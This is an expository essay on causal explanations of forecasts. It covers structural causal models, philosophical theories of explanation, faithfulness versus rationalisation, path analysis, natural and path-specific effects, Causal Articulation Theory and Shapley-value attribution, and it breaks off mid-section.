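# Explaining forecasts by causal pathways: mechanisms, rationalisations and what users gain

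## Explanation by mechanism and rationalisation

A predictive model is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that takes in measurements and returns a prediction about something nobody has observed yet, such as whether a borrower will default or how hard the wind will blow tomorrow. A prediction about the future is called a forecast. People who use forecasts often want to know why a forecast came out as it did, both to decide whether to believe it and to decide what to do about it. One way to answer is to name the causes at work and trace how they lead to the outcome, which is called explanation by causal pathways. Such an explanation can be good science and still have nothing to do with how the model produced the forecast.

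In an invented example, a harbour master has a program that puts the chance of a gale tomorrow at 80 per cent. The program uses a single formula, fitted to old harbour records, to convert the reading of the barometer on the harbour wall into a chance of a gale. The harbour master asks why the chance is so high and gets two accounts. The barometer account is that the dial reads 978 hectopascals (the usual unit of air pressure), and that a gale followed about eight in ten such readings in the records. The weather-map account is that a deep area of low pressure is coming in from the sea, and the steep difference in pressure around it will drive strong winds.

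Only the barometer account describes what produced the 80 per cent, though the weather-map account is better meteorology and most people would rather have it. The formula doesn't use a weather map, so if the barometer had jammed at 1030, the program would have returned a low chance of a gale even with the same storm on its way.

### The terms, in three variables

A *mechanism* is the set of parts and dependencies that produce an outcome, such that changing one of them would change the outcome in a stated way. A *structural causal model* writes a mechanism down as equations, one for each variable. Each equation states how its variable arises from its direct causes and from noise, meaning everything the model leaves out. In the formal version that Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, use, the model has four ingredients: the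 variables people observe, the background variables they don't, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background ones. For the harbour, with made-up numbers, three equations will do:

- pressure = whatever the weather brings
- barometer = pressure + instrument error
- wind = 40 + 2 × (1000 − pressure) + gusts

Pressure is in hectopascals and wind in kilometres per hour. A *causal graph* is a diagram of the same model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here one arrow runs from pressure to the barometer and another from pressure to wind. A *pathway* is a route along the arrows from a cause to the outcome in the forecast, so there is a pathway to wind from pressure but not from the barometer.

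Suppose somebody reads 960 on the dial. Pressure is then probably about 960 too, and the third equation gives a wind of about 120. This is reasoning from an observation, and the dial works well for it. If somebody instead opens the case and pushes the needle to 960, that is an *intervention*, written do(barometer = 960). It replaces the barometer's equation with the constant 960 and leaves the other two equations alone, so the expected wind doesn't change.

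A *counterfactual* concerns one case that has already happened. Last Tuesday the pressure was 980, the dial showed 982 and the wind blew at 85. The equations give a wind of 80 before gusts, so gusts supplied the other 5, and the instrument error was 2. Had the pressure been 995 that day, with the same noise, the dial would have shown 997 and the wind would have been 40 + 10 + 5 = 55. A counterfactual requires more knowledge than an intervention because the calculation needs the noise of that particular Tuesday. Lee and colleagues treat observation, intervention and counterfactual as three levels of a hierarchy, and they stress that data from a lower level are not enough to answer questions at a higher one. For example, a century of barometer and wind logs would not be enough on its own to work out what happens when someone pushes the needle.

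### What philosophers have asked of an explanation

The modern debate starts with the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "by laws"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits its most influential statement to Carl Hempel, in works of 1942, 1948 and 1965. For Hempel, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and the conditions that preceded it. Ross, in *Explanation in Biology*, retells Hempel's example of a mercury thermometer placed in boiling water. The mercury column first dips, because the glass warms and expands before the heat reaches the mercury, and then climbs, because mercury expands more than glass. Given the laws of expansion and the hot water, the dip and the climb were, in Hempel's phrase, "to be expected".

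Hempel held that explanation and prediction share a logical form and differ only in whether people already know the outcome. The deduction that explains what a thermometer does in the water would be a prediction if made before the thermometer went in. This should appeal to anyone who builds forecasting models, because it means a good enough forecast already contains its explanation. But Hempel's theory deals only with logical form, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* notes, and includes nothing about a physical connection between the event and the facts that supposedly explain it.

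The barometer is the classic counterexample. Its falling needle reliably predicts storms but does not explain them, since falling air pressure explains both. A related difficulty is that, given the sun's position and the laws of optics, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the length of the shadow. Only the first deduction is an explanation, because the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

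James Woodward's remedy, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), was to define causes by intervention. As Ross presents it, X is a cause of Y if intervening to change X, in given background conditions, would change Y, and a causal explanation cites the factors that make this difference. The pressure meets this condition, but the needle does not. The intervention doesn't have to be one that anyone can carry out. The moon counts as a cause of the tides, although no one can move it, because theory and evidence support a claim about what would happen if someone did.

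The same approach requires a point of comparison, which users of forecasts tend to leave vague. Lee and colleagues give the example of American growth at 2 per cent, where the explanation may be quite different if the comparison is with an expected 5 per cent or with a shrinking economy elsewhere. The harbour master who asks "why 80 per cent?" presumably wants to know why the figure is 80 rather than the 30 that is normal for the season.

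Mechanists, such as the philosopher Carl Craver, want more than a list of difference-makers. They hold that an explanation should describe a system's parts and how they act on one another, as one would explain a watch by its gears. They consider a bare chain of causes a sketch at best. Ross disagrees, which matters for forecasting. Biologists explain how living things break down glucose by describing a pathway of ten chemical steps that nearly all species share. The enzymes that drive these steps vary between species, so an explanation that included them would no longer cover what the species have in common. On Ross's view, a pathway deliberately omits such detail and instead maps what can lead to what.

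An economist who traces a price rise from oil to freight to the shop shelf is describing a pathway in Ross's sense. The definition of mechanism above is similar, since it requires that a change in a part should change the outcome but doesn't require details of how the part works. But the mechanists are right that the less an account includes about how each step works, the harder it is to judge whether the step will still hold when conditions change, which is when people most want a forecast.

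### True of the model, true of the world

An account of a forecast is *faithful* if it is true of the model's computation. It can also be true of the causes at work in the world. The two are easy to confuse, partly because of the field's vocabulary. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanation" in machine learning refers to understanding how a model works, not how the world works. Neither kind of truth guarantees the other, so an account can be right about both the model and the world, only the model, only the world, or neither.

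An explanation can be true of both the weather and the program that forecasts it. The weather-map account was already right about the weather. If the harbour buys a new program that computes wind from the pressure map, the same account also becomes faithful to the program.

An explanation can be true of a model but false of the world. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays, which Zech and colleagues found was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, a mark of the type of X-ray machine. An explanation that names the word as a reason for the network's output is faithful to the network, but it does not explain anyone's illness.

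An account can be right about the weather but wrong about how the model made its forecast, as the weather-map account is when it is given for the old barometer program. This is the hardest combination to catch, because an expert who checks the account against what she knows about weather will find nothing wrong with it.

An explanation can be false about both the formula and the weather. Suppose somebody tells the harbour master that the chance of a gale is high because tomorrow is a full moon. The formula has no input for the moon, and the moon does not cause gales.

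*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The model reflected the data accurately, since asthmatic patients did die less often, but this was because hospitals treated them more aggressively. It would therefore be correct to say that asthma lowered a patient's score, but wrong to conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia.

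Yet asthma did affect survival through treatment, a pathway the score left out. If a hospital used the score to decide who gets intensive care, it would endanger the patients marked as safe by withholding the treatment that had made the score correct. Users could recognise this danger from an explanation that names the pathway, but not from a single number for the influence of asthma.

### What makes an account a rationalisation

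A *rationalisation* is an account given as the reason for an output that does not describe what produced the output. The weather-map account of the barometer program is a rationalisation, even though it is right about the weather.

The definition depends on where the account comes from, not on when it is given. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses the moves in a game and a separate model, trained to produce what human players had said in the past, puts the strategy into words. Its explanations may sound plausible, but the training does not ensure that they describe why the first model moved as it did. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, make the same complaint about generated rationales in general, which translate a model's internal state into ordinary language without any causal guarantee that the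 translation is correct. They think explanations with a true causal reading serve honesty best, and they question whether explanations based on non-causal relationships are honest towards the people who receive them.

A *post-hoc explanation* is one computed after the prediction, and it may or may not be a rationalisation. If an engineer changes one input to the barometer program, runs it again and reports the new number, the report came after the forecast but still states a fact about the program. An explanation that comes first can also be a rationalisation, since a language model can write out its reasons before its answer and misstate them. An explanation produced without consulting the model may give the right reason by chance. It is then faithful and not a rationalisation, but nobody has grounds to rely on the next explanation from the same source.

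Other writers use "rationalisation" less critically. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists it with justification and evidence as ordinary roles that information about a model can play. The paper also cites Biran and McKeown, for whom a justification conveys why one should believe a prediction is correct, whether or not it matches how the system works. The weather-map account is a good justification for taking in the boats, but it becomes a rationalisation when someone passes it off as how the program reached its forecast.

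People also rationalise their decisions. Lipton notes that "leadership" and "originality" in college admissions have often been used to disguise racial or gender discrimination. He warns that designers who tune explanations to please their audience may, deliberately or not, build algorithms that produce plausible but misleading explanations.

### Open models and black boxes

Lipton sorts the methods for making models intelligible into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. It can mean that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known properties, such as always reaching the same solution. Post-hoc explanation gives further information about a model whose workings may stay obscure. It can be a verbal account, a picture,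 a simple approximation near one case, or a set of similar past cases.

He argues that simple models aren't always easy to interpret. A deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In a linear model, the weight on vaccination can suggest that it lowers or raises flu risk, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity. The weight is easy to read, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a causal effect.

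Rudin takes a much stricter position. For high-stakes decisions, she wants people to stop explaining black boxes, meaning models that are too complicated to comprehend or are kept secret for commercial reasons, and to use models whose form makes them interpretable from the start. Her central argument concerns the most common kind of post-hoc explanation, a second model that imitates the first. If it imitated the original perfectly, it would be equivalent to the original and nobody would need the black box, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

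Agreement isn't enough either, because an imitation can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too, beyond age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can track the scores even if COMPAS makes no separate use of it. She doesn't claim to know that COMPAS makes no separate use of race, but its formula is secret, and ProPublica's model could not show whether it does.

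Rudin rejects the common objection that interpretable models predict less well, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. With that many entries, if clerks mistype one in a hundred, more than half of all questionnaires contain an error. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results and fix the data improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did.

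This is strong evidence for courts and power grids. It is weaker for images and sound, where neural networks have a real advantage, as Sokol and Flach point out in their reply. They add that many systems already exist that nobody can rebuild. Their main objection is that people may not understand a model even if it is transparent. They define explainability as reasoning applied to transparent information in the light of the listener's background knowledge, with understanding as the result. A small decision tree meets this definition, but most people can do nothing with a huge one, even though it is just as transparent because every branch can be read. Even a small tree can mislead. In a study by Bell and colleagues that they cite, people without technical training assumed that the question at the top of the tree was the most important, which isn't always true.

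Sokol and Flach suggest using an algorithm to extract explanations from a decision tree that is too large to read. The algorithm can go from the leaf where a case ended up to a neighbouring leaf with a different outcome and report what separates them. Although this explanation is computed after the fact, it is correct about the tree. But they warn repeatedly that off-the-shelf post-hoc tools that work with any model tend to have poor fidelity.

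In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) make the stronger claim that post-hoc accounts can, under certain conditions, be just as faithful as transparency from the start. They argue that the quality of a post-hoc account depends on the source of its information. An account drawn directly from the model and its inputs is truthful even if a separate algorithm retrieves it later, but one drawn from a second model that imitates the first may not be.

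This seems right. Rudin's proof that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that imitate a model. It doesn't apply to a partial explanation taken from the model itself, which can leave things out without getting anything wrong. She partly concedes this when she says that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem with the X-ray network. Sokol and Vogt also concede something to her, since they think models constrained by domain knowledge are the best choice for fields like healthcare. The remaining disagreement is mostly practical, about how often such models are feasible and who has to read them.

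None of this shows what causes events in the world. The three CORELS rules, for example, are fully visible, but they do not explain why young men get arrested.

### Three tests

The test of origin is whether an account comes from what produced the output, and it separates an explanation from a rationalisation. We can apply it by asking how someone arrived at the account. The barometer account came from reading the formula, whereas the weather-map account came from knowledge of weather and would have been the same whatever the program contained.

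Woodward's condition is that an account should predict what happens under a change. The change can be to the model's inputs or to the world, and an account can pass one version of the condition and fail the other. If someone pushes the barometer's needle, the program's output changes, as the barometer account implies and the weather-map account does not. But the wind stays the same, so the barometer is useless for predicting the effects of changes in the world, and the weather map is needed. A user who wants to act on a forecast needs an account that passes the version about the world.

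An account of a forecast may cover only part of the output. Suppose a later harbour program reads the barometer, the season and the sea temperature, and returns 80 per cent where 30 is normal. An account that explains only 20 of the extra 50 points, by tracing them to the barometer, may be accurate but leaves the other 30 unexplained. Lee and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule for dividing credit, so that the shares of the separate variables sum exactly to their joint effect. A correct total is weak evidence that the shares are right, though, because anyone can write down three numbers that add up to 50. An account may also apply to too few cases, so that it is accurate about tomorrow's gale but no help with next week's. Sokol and Flach, following Kulesza and colleagues, distinguish the soundness of an understanding, which is its accuracy about a particular case, from its completeness,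 which is how well it holds in general.

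## Theory: splitting a forecast along causal paths

If a forecast comes from a structural causal model with simple enough equations, those equations determine how much each cause contributed and by which route. Sewall Wright, a geneticist at the US Department of Agriculture, proposed a method for calculating these contributions, called path analysis, in 1918 and described it more fully in 1920 and 1921. According to Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis*, early users wanted to know how much of a guinea pig's colouring came from its genes and how much from its environment, and whether temperature, humidity, radiation or wind contributed most to water loss in plants. Biologists were slow to adopt the method, but social scientists took it up in the second half of the twentieth century.

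### Multiplying along a path

Path analysis gives each arrow in a causal graph a coefficient, which is the change in the effect when the cause rises by one unit and the effect's other direct causes stay fixed. A path's contribution is the product of the coefficients along it. A cause's total effect is the sum of the contributions of all the paths that lead from it to the outcome.

Wright (1934), in *The Method of Path Coefficients*, described the method's purpose as relating the correlations between variables to the functional relations among them. He measured variables in standard deviations, so his rule also gives correlations. In the harbour example, the correlation between the barometer and the wind is the product of the standardised coefficients on the two arrows from pressure. An explanation by pathways leaves out such correlations, so the forecaster has to know which way the arrows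 point. A later section covers this problem.

Suppose an economist forecasts shop prices from the oil price, as in the chain from oil to freight to the shop shelf. X is the oil price, M is the cost of freight and Y is the forecast shop price. U is whatever else moves freight costs, such as a dock strike. All four are departures from normal, so every baseline is zero. The numbers are invented:

- M = 0.6X + U
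- Y = 0.5X + 0.8M

The economist sees that oil is at 1 and freight at 1.1. Oil accounts for 0.6 of the freight cost, so U must be 0.5. The forecast is 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.38, and it has three pathways:

| Pathway | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Oil to prices directly | 1 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Oil to freight to prices | 1 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Strike to freight to prices | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
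| Forecast | | 1.38 |

The second equation alone attributes 0.50 to oil and 0.88 to freight. Those numbers also add up to 1.38 and accurately describe the last step of the calculation, but 0.50 understates the effect of oil returning to normal. The forecast would then fall by 0.98, to 0.40, because the lower oil price would also reduce the freight cost. If the strike ended instead, the forecast would fall to 0.98. If the government held freight at its normal cost, do(M = 0), both routes through freight would close and the forecast would be 0.50.

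The shares depend on the baseline. If the normal oil price were 0.5 on the same scale, the normal forecast would be 0.49, and the rise in oil above normal would contribute only 0.25 directly and 0.24 through freight. The strike would still contribute 0.40. The forecast itself would not change, but the amount attributed to oil would halve because the oil price is being compared with a different baseline.

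A complete list of pathways quickly becomes too long to read as a model grows. If a model has 20 ordered variables, each with an arrow to every later one, there are 262,144 paths from the first to the last. Any usable account of a large model has to group paths or leave some out.

### Direct and indirect effects when the equations are not linear

The multiplication rule requires linear equations, in which an extra unit of a cause always has the same effect. Many forecasting models use curved or branching equations instead, so an arrow has no single coefficient to multiply.

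*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defined the effects for equations of any shape. It built on Robins and Greenland's 1992 counterfactual analysis of the problem. In the formulas below, x₀ is the baseline value of the cause and x₁ is its new value. M(x₀) is the value the intermediate variable would take at baseline, and Y(x₁, M(x₀)) is the outcome when the cause changes to x₁ but the intermediate variable stays at M(x₀). E is the average over cases.

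- Total effect = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]
- Controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(x₁, m)] − E[Y(x₀, m)]
- Natural direct effect = E[Y(x₁, M(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]
- Natural indirect effect = E[Y(x₀, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀)]

The controlled effect is calculated with the intermediate variable fixed at a chosen value m for everyone, while the natural effects use a value that each case would have had anyway. In the price example, with the strike on, the forecast at normal oil is 0.40. Raising oil to 1 while freight stays at 0.5 gives 0.90, so the natural direct effect is 0.50. Leaving oil at 0 in the price equation while freight moves to 1.1 gives 0.88, so the natural indirect effect is 0.48. Both effects equal Wright's products, as they always do in a linear model.

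Separating the two effects can matter a great deal when they have opposite signs. Pearl retells Hesslow's example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also encourages thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill raises the risk by one path and lowers it by another. The pill's forecast effect on thrombosis rates could be near zero even if both paths were strong. That forecast would then fail in a population where few of the women were likely to become pregnant anyway. Pearl argues that the direct effect is a stable biological relationship, whereas the total effect changes with marital status and other factors that affect pregnancy.

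Longer chains need *path-specific effects*. Suppose X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y, with the invented equations Z = X, W = X + 2Z and Y = Z + 3W. Moving X from 0 to 1 raises Y by 10. How much of that travels along X → Z → W → Y? Holding Z or W constant is no use, since both have to change for anything to travel along that path. Pearl instead changes the inputs to each equation separately. Arrows on the chosen path carry new values and all other arrows carry baseline values. W receives the new Z but the old X, so W = 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. Y receives the new W but the old Z, so Y = 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. The effect of that path is 6, which is also the product 1 × 2 × 3. The procedure works for nonlinear equations too. Leaving out the noise, the formula is

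- Path-specific effect = f_Y(Z(x₀), f_W(x₀, Z(x₁))) − Y(x₀)

where f_W and f_Y are the equations for W and Y. Z appears in it twice with two different values, although it is the same variable in the same case.

A forecaster who has the equations on a computer can do this easily by rerunning the program with the mixture of old and new inputs that the formula requires. The result is exact for the model but needs much more support as a claim about the world. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. To measure the drug's natural direct effect, an experimenter would have to give each treated patient the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without the drug. Robins and Greenland pointed out that this requires testing the same people both with and without the drug, which an ordinary randomised trial with two groups can't do.

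Assumptions can fill the gap. If the noise terms in the different equations are independent and nothing else influences both X and M, Pearl shows that ordinary data identify the average effect:

- Natural direct effect = Σₘ [E(Y | x₁, m) − E(Y | x₀, m)] × P(m | x₀)

The formula takes the difference in outcomes between the two values of the cause at each level m of the intermediate variable, then averages these differences, weighted by how common each level is under the baseline. The path-specific effect through Z and W is harder to identify. Even with independent noise, we need to know more about the equations, such as that they are linear.

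*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) also argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if someone can make clear how to carry out the intervention in practice. Pearl has some answers to this. A manufacturer might remove the drug's side effect, cutting the path through headaches without controlling anyone's aspirin use. A law against asking job applicants their gender would close the direct path from gender to hiring, if employers had no other sign of it, and leave the path through qualifications. For many forecasts, the intervention is much less obvious. For example, it is hard to see how anyone could make freight costs behave as if the oil price had never moved.

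### Where the shares stop adding up

In the price example, the natural direct and indirect effects, 0.50 and 0.48, add up to the total effect of oil, 0.98, because the model is linear. Suppose instead that M = X and Y = X × M. Moving X from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. For the natural direct effect, X moves to 1 while M stays at 0, so Y is 1 × 0 = 0. For the natural indirect effect, M moves to 1 while X stays at 0 in the equation for Y, so Y is 0 × 1 = 0. Both effects are zero, even though the total effect is 1.

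Pearl describes a patient who nearly fits these equations. He takes aspirin if and only if he is on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If he is given the drug but his aspirin is kept at its untreated level of none, he doesn't recover. If aspirin does nothing on its own, giving him aspirin without the drug doesn't help either, so he recovers only when he takes both.

We could divide the rise in Y between the two paths by switching them on one at a time. If the direct path is switched on first, Y stays at 0 until the path through M is also switched on, so the indirect path gets 1 and the direct path gets 0. In the opposite order, the direct path gets 1 and the indirect path gets 0. The equations give no reason to prefer either order, so the choice of order determines which path gets the credit.

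Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect of going from x₀ to x₁ equals the natural direct effect of that change minus the natural indirect effect of going back from x₁ to x₀. In a linear model, the indirect effect of going back has the same size as that of going forward but the opposite sign, so the direct and indirect effects of going forward add up to the total. In the example above, reversing the change along either path lowers the product by 1, because removing either factor brings it to zero.

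One could average over the orders, as in Shapley Flow, a method for dividing credit among the arrows of a graph. Each path would then get 0.5. But a user who sees 0.5 for each path may well conclude that blocking one would halve the effect, when it would remove all of it. An accurate report for this case would show 0 for the direct path alone, 0 for the indirect path alone, and 1 for the *interaction*, the part of the effect that requires both paths.

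Most interactions are less extreme. Suppose high oil prices make freight costs hit the shops harder, so that Y = 0.5X + 0.8M + 0.3XM. With oil at 1 and freight at 1.1, as before, the forecast is 1.71. It divides as follows:

| Part of the forecast | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Strike, with oil at normal | 0.40 |
| Oil directly, with freight as it would have been | 0.65 |
| Oil through freight, with oil at normal in the price equation | 0.48 |
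| Interaction between oil's two paths | 0.18 |
| Forecast | 1.71 |

Without the interaction row, the report would have to include that row's 0.18 in the other effects. It could show 0.65 direct and 0.66 indirect, or 0.83 direct and 0.48 indirect, and the total would be the same. A reader would think the two paths were equally important in the first version, but that the direct path was nearly twice as strong in the second. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) makes the same point about epidemiologists' statistical models, where the interaction coefficient can be counted in either effect.

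Even with the extra row, the table does not separately show the interaction between oil and the strike. Of the 0.65 that oil contributes directly, 0.15 exists only because the strike had already raised freight costs, and it would vanish if the strike ended. A model with many interacting causes has many such terms, so a short report must merge some of them, but it can still list which terms were merged and into what.

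### Explanations in words from the equations

Most users would rather read a sentence than a table. In *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)*, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026) propose generating that sentence from the structural causal model. They object that large language models routinely produce fluent rationalisations that misdescribe how the data arose. Their complaint is mainly that these explanations are false about the world, not that they are unfaithful to a model.

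Causal Articulation Theory uses a small set of logical rules to answer why-questions about individual cases, working backwards through the causal graph. Its first version covers static linear models. *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, an earlier paper from the same group (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021), contains an earlier form of the rules. Its running example is a patient called Hans, whose mobility score is 26.2 when the average is 35.6. In the example's graph, age affects diet and health, diet affects health, and health affects mobility. Age harms health, and the other effects are positive.

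The question "why is Hans's mobility bad?" is valid only if his mobility really is below average. If it is, the procedure takes each direct cause of mobility and applies these rules:

- "Because" applies if the cause departs from its average in the direction that would push the outcome the way it went.
- "Although" applies if the cause departs from its average in the direction that would push the outcome the other way.
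- "Mostly" goes to the cause with the largest coefficient, if there is more than one.

The procedure then repeats this step for each cause and stops at variables with no causes in the graph. Hans's mobility is bad because his health is bad. His health is bad mostly because he is old, although he eats well. The result distinguishes direct causes from indirect ones and shows the direction of each effect. When the group ran CXPlain, a method that scores the importance of inputs, on the same example, it ranked age first, then diet, then health. The ranking did not show that health was the only direct cause or that age and diet worked in opposite directions.

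As printed in 2021, however, the formulas for the first two rules reverse the roles of Hans's age and diet in the group's own explanation. They imply that he is in bad health because he eats well, although he is old. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) restates the rules in a form that gives the intended result.

An example about kidney stones contains a similar slip. Overall, 78 per cent of patients recovered after open surgery and 83 per cent after percutaneous nephrolithotomy. Open surgery nevertheless did better for both small stones (93 against 87 per cent) and large ones (73 against 69), because stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the recovery. The 2021 paper explains that a patient failed to recover because of a large stone, *although* he had the percutaneous procedure. By the rules this should be another "because", since that procedure lowers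 the chance of recovery once stone size is taken into account. "Although" would be right only if the overall percentages were causal effects.

A deeper problem with the "mostly" rule is that it compares coefficients and ignores how far each cause has moved. In the price example, freight has a coefficient of 0.8 and oil 0.5, so the rule gives "prices are high mostly because freight is high". That is reasonable when freight contributes 0.88 of the 1.38. But if oil is at 3 and freight is unusually cheap for other reasons, with U at −1.7, then freight is at 0.1 and contributes only 0.08 of a forecast of 1.58. The rule would still put "mostly" on freight. Unless the variables are standardised, as Wright's were, a change of units can also change which cause the rule picks. The sentence also leaves out the strike, which supplied 0.40 of the original forecast, because noise has no name in the graph.

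To avoid repetition, the procedure also leaves out the arrow from age to diet, which can change the explanation's meaning. The base equations that Dhami and Kersting use for their simulated patients are diet = 0.5 × age and health = −0.2 × age + 0.6 × diet. By Wright's rule, age has a direct effect of −0.2 on health and an effect through diet of 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.3. The total is +0.1, so in these equations a younger Hans with the same noise would be in slightly *worse* health. "Because he is old" correctly describes the direct effect of age but is wrong about what would happen if his age were different. Readers could see this from a list of pathways with their signs and sizes, but not from the verbal explanation.

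### Tests with people, learned graphs and time

The 2026 paper by Zečević, Dhami and Kersting includes a user study that compares their explanations with people's causal judgments in everyday domains. In the 2021 survey, which had the same aim, 22 people considered four examples with two to four variables each: mountain temperature, recovery from illness, a car's remaining mileage, and health. They saw no data, and judged from experience whether one variable in each pair caused the other and in which direction. Where an effect had several causes, they also judged which mattered most. The researchers built a graph from the answers and ran their procedure on it.

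The most common graph for each example produced explanations that all matched the correct ones, but a graph assembled from the most popular individual arrows gave the wrong explanation for recovery. None of the 22 participants drew the arrow from a patient's earlier condition to the choice of treatment, which is the arrow that misleads people about the kidney stones. The explanation of why a patient didn't recover still matched because it doesn't use that arrow. Matching explanations are therefore weak evidence that two people, or a person and a program, use the same causal graph. The survey also didn't give participants an explanation to use, so it can't show whether explanations help people understand or decide better.

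Programs did worse than people on the same examples. When Zečević and colleagues used NOTEARS, a program that learns a linear causal graph from data, on the records that included Hans, it got the direction of an effect wrong. The resulting explanation was that his health was bad mostly *because* of his good diet. The true equations behind those records weren't linear. The explanation followed correctly from the learned graph, so it was faithful to the model but false about health. The error was easy to notice because the explanation was absurd, but a wrong arrow between two unfamiliar economic indicators might go unnoticed.

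The group also tried using explanations to learn graphs better. They generated 70 random linear models, gave NOTEARS only 10 data points from each, and penalised it when its graph implied explanations that differed from the correct ones. With this penalty, its graphs had fewer false arrows. The group says more experiments are needed to establish a significant improvement. The method also requires correct explanations, which users usually lack.

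The extension to time is more relevant to forecasts. The 2026 theory covers temporal models and the actions of agents, with one example from forecasting and another from a simple video game. Dhami and Kersting developed an earlier version using 10,000 simulated patient records, each with 50 yearly steps. In each year of the simulation, 40 per cent of a variable's value comes from that year's equations and 60 per cent from its own value the year before. The procedure builds a tree from the variable being explained back to its causes in the same year and the previous one, up to a depth that the user sets. It can drop weak causes, and it merges years with the same pattern into phrases such as "consistently below average". If the user hides an intermediate variable, a new arrow replaces it, and the arrow's coefficient is the product of the old ones, as in Wright's rule.

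For Hans, this produces the explanation that his mobility has been low for three years, mostly because each year it had been low the year before, and also because his health was poor. Explanations like this are probably accurate for many time-series forecasts, since the best predictor of next month's inflation is often this month's, but they don't help much if the user wants to know how the trouble started. To find that out, the user has to follow the tree back to the point where some other variable caused the change, but the "mostly" rule keeps selecting the variable's own past.

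The same weakness appears in the video game, where the true mechanism is known. Dhami and Kersting programmed a player to collect a power-up if there was one, then attack the enemy, then run for the goal, with occasional random lapses. They recorded 500 games and used three statistical methods to learn a graph from them. With two of the graphs, the procedure's explanation was that the player was heading for the enemy "mostly" because it had been heading there a moment earlier. Both explanations also included the fact that the player already had the power-up, which is the condition in the program. The explanation from the third graph left out the power-up and included the enemy's existence as a reason instead.

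Sentences like these are faithful to a forecast only if the structural causal model they come from also produced the forecast. An economist who fits equations to a neural network's forecast afterwards can't claim this, because the network produced the forecast.

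## Theory: dividing credit among a model's inputs

A neural network's forecast can't be traced from cause to effect through a short list of equations, but anyone who can run the network can change its inputs and see how the forecast changes. The most common kind of post-hoc explanation does this to score how much each input contributed to one prediction. For example, a loan applicant might learn that her salary raised her predicted chance of repaying by 6 percentage points and that an old bankruptcy lowered it by 10. This is called *feature attribution*, because computer scientists call an input a feature.

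The best-known tools are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or smoothing over patches of a picture, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily and penalising complicated formulas. The weights in this formula are the explanation. The formula therefore imitates the model, which Rudin objects to, although it only has to be accurate near one case.

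*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME's weighting and penalty were rules of thumb, and they wanted scores that meet three conditions. The scores, plus a fixed starting value, must add up to the prediction. An absent input must score zero. If a change to the model makes an input contribute at least as much as before in every circumstance, that input's score must not fall. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three conditions. Lloyd Shapley published these values in 1953 as a way to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

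### The formula, and what "leaving out" means

Suppose the inputs join the prediction one at a time. Before any of them join, the forecast is the average forecast, and once they have all joined it is the actual one. Each input gets credit for the change that occurs when it joins. Since that change can depend on which inputs are already there, the Shapley value is an average over every possible order:

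- φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, n is the number of inputs, and S runs over every set of the other inputs. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S join before i. The second bracket is the amount i then adds. Two inputs have two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. Twenty inputs can form over a million sets, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

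The difficulty is in v(S), the forecast when only the inputs in S are known. A model that needs both an oil price and a freight cost won't run on the oil price alone, so something has to stand in for freight. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, compare three ways to fill the gap:

- **Marginal:** average over the missing inputs' usual values, whatever the known inputs are. v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
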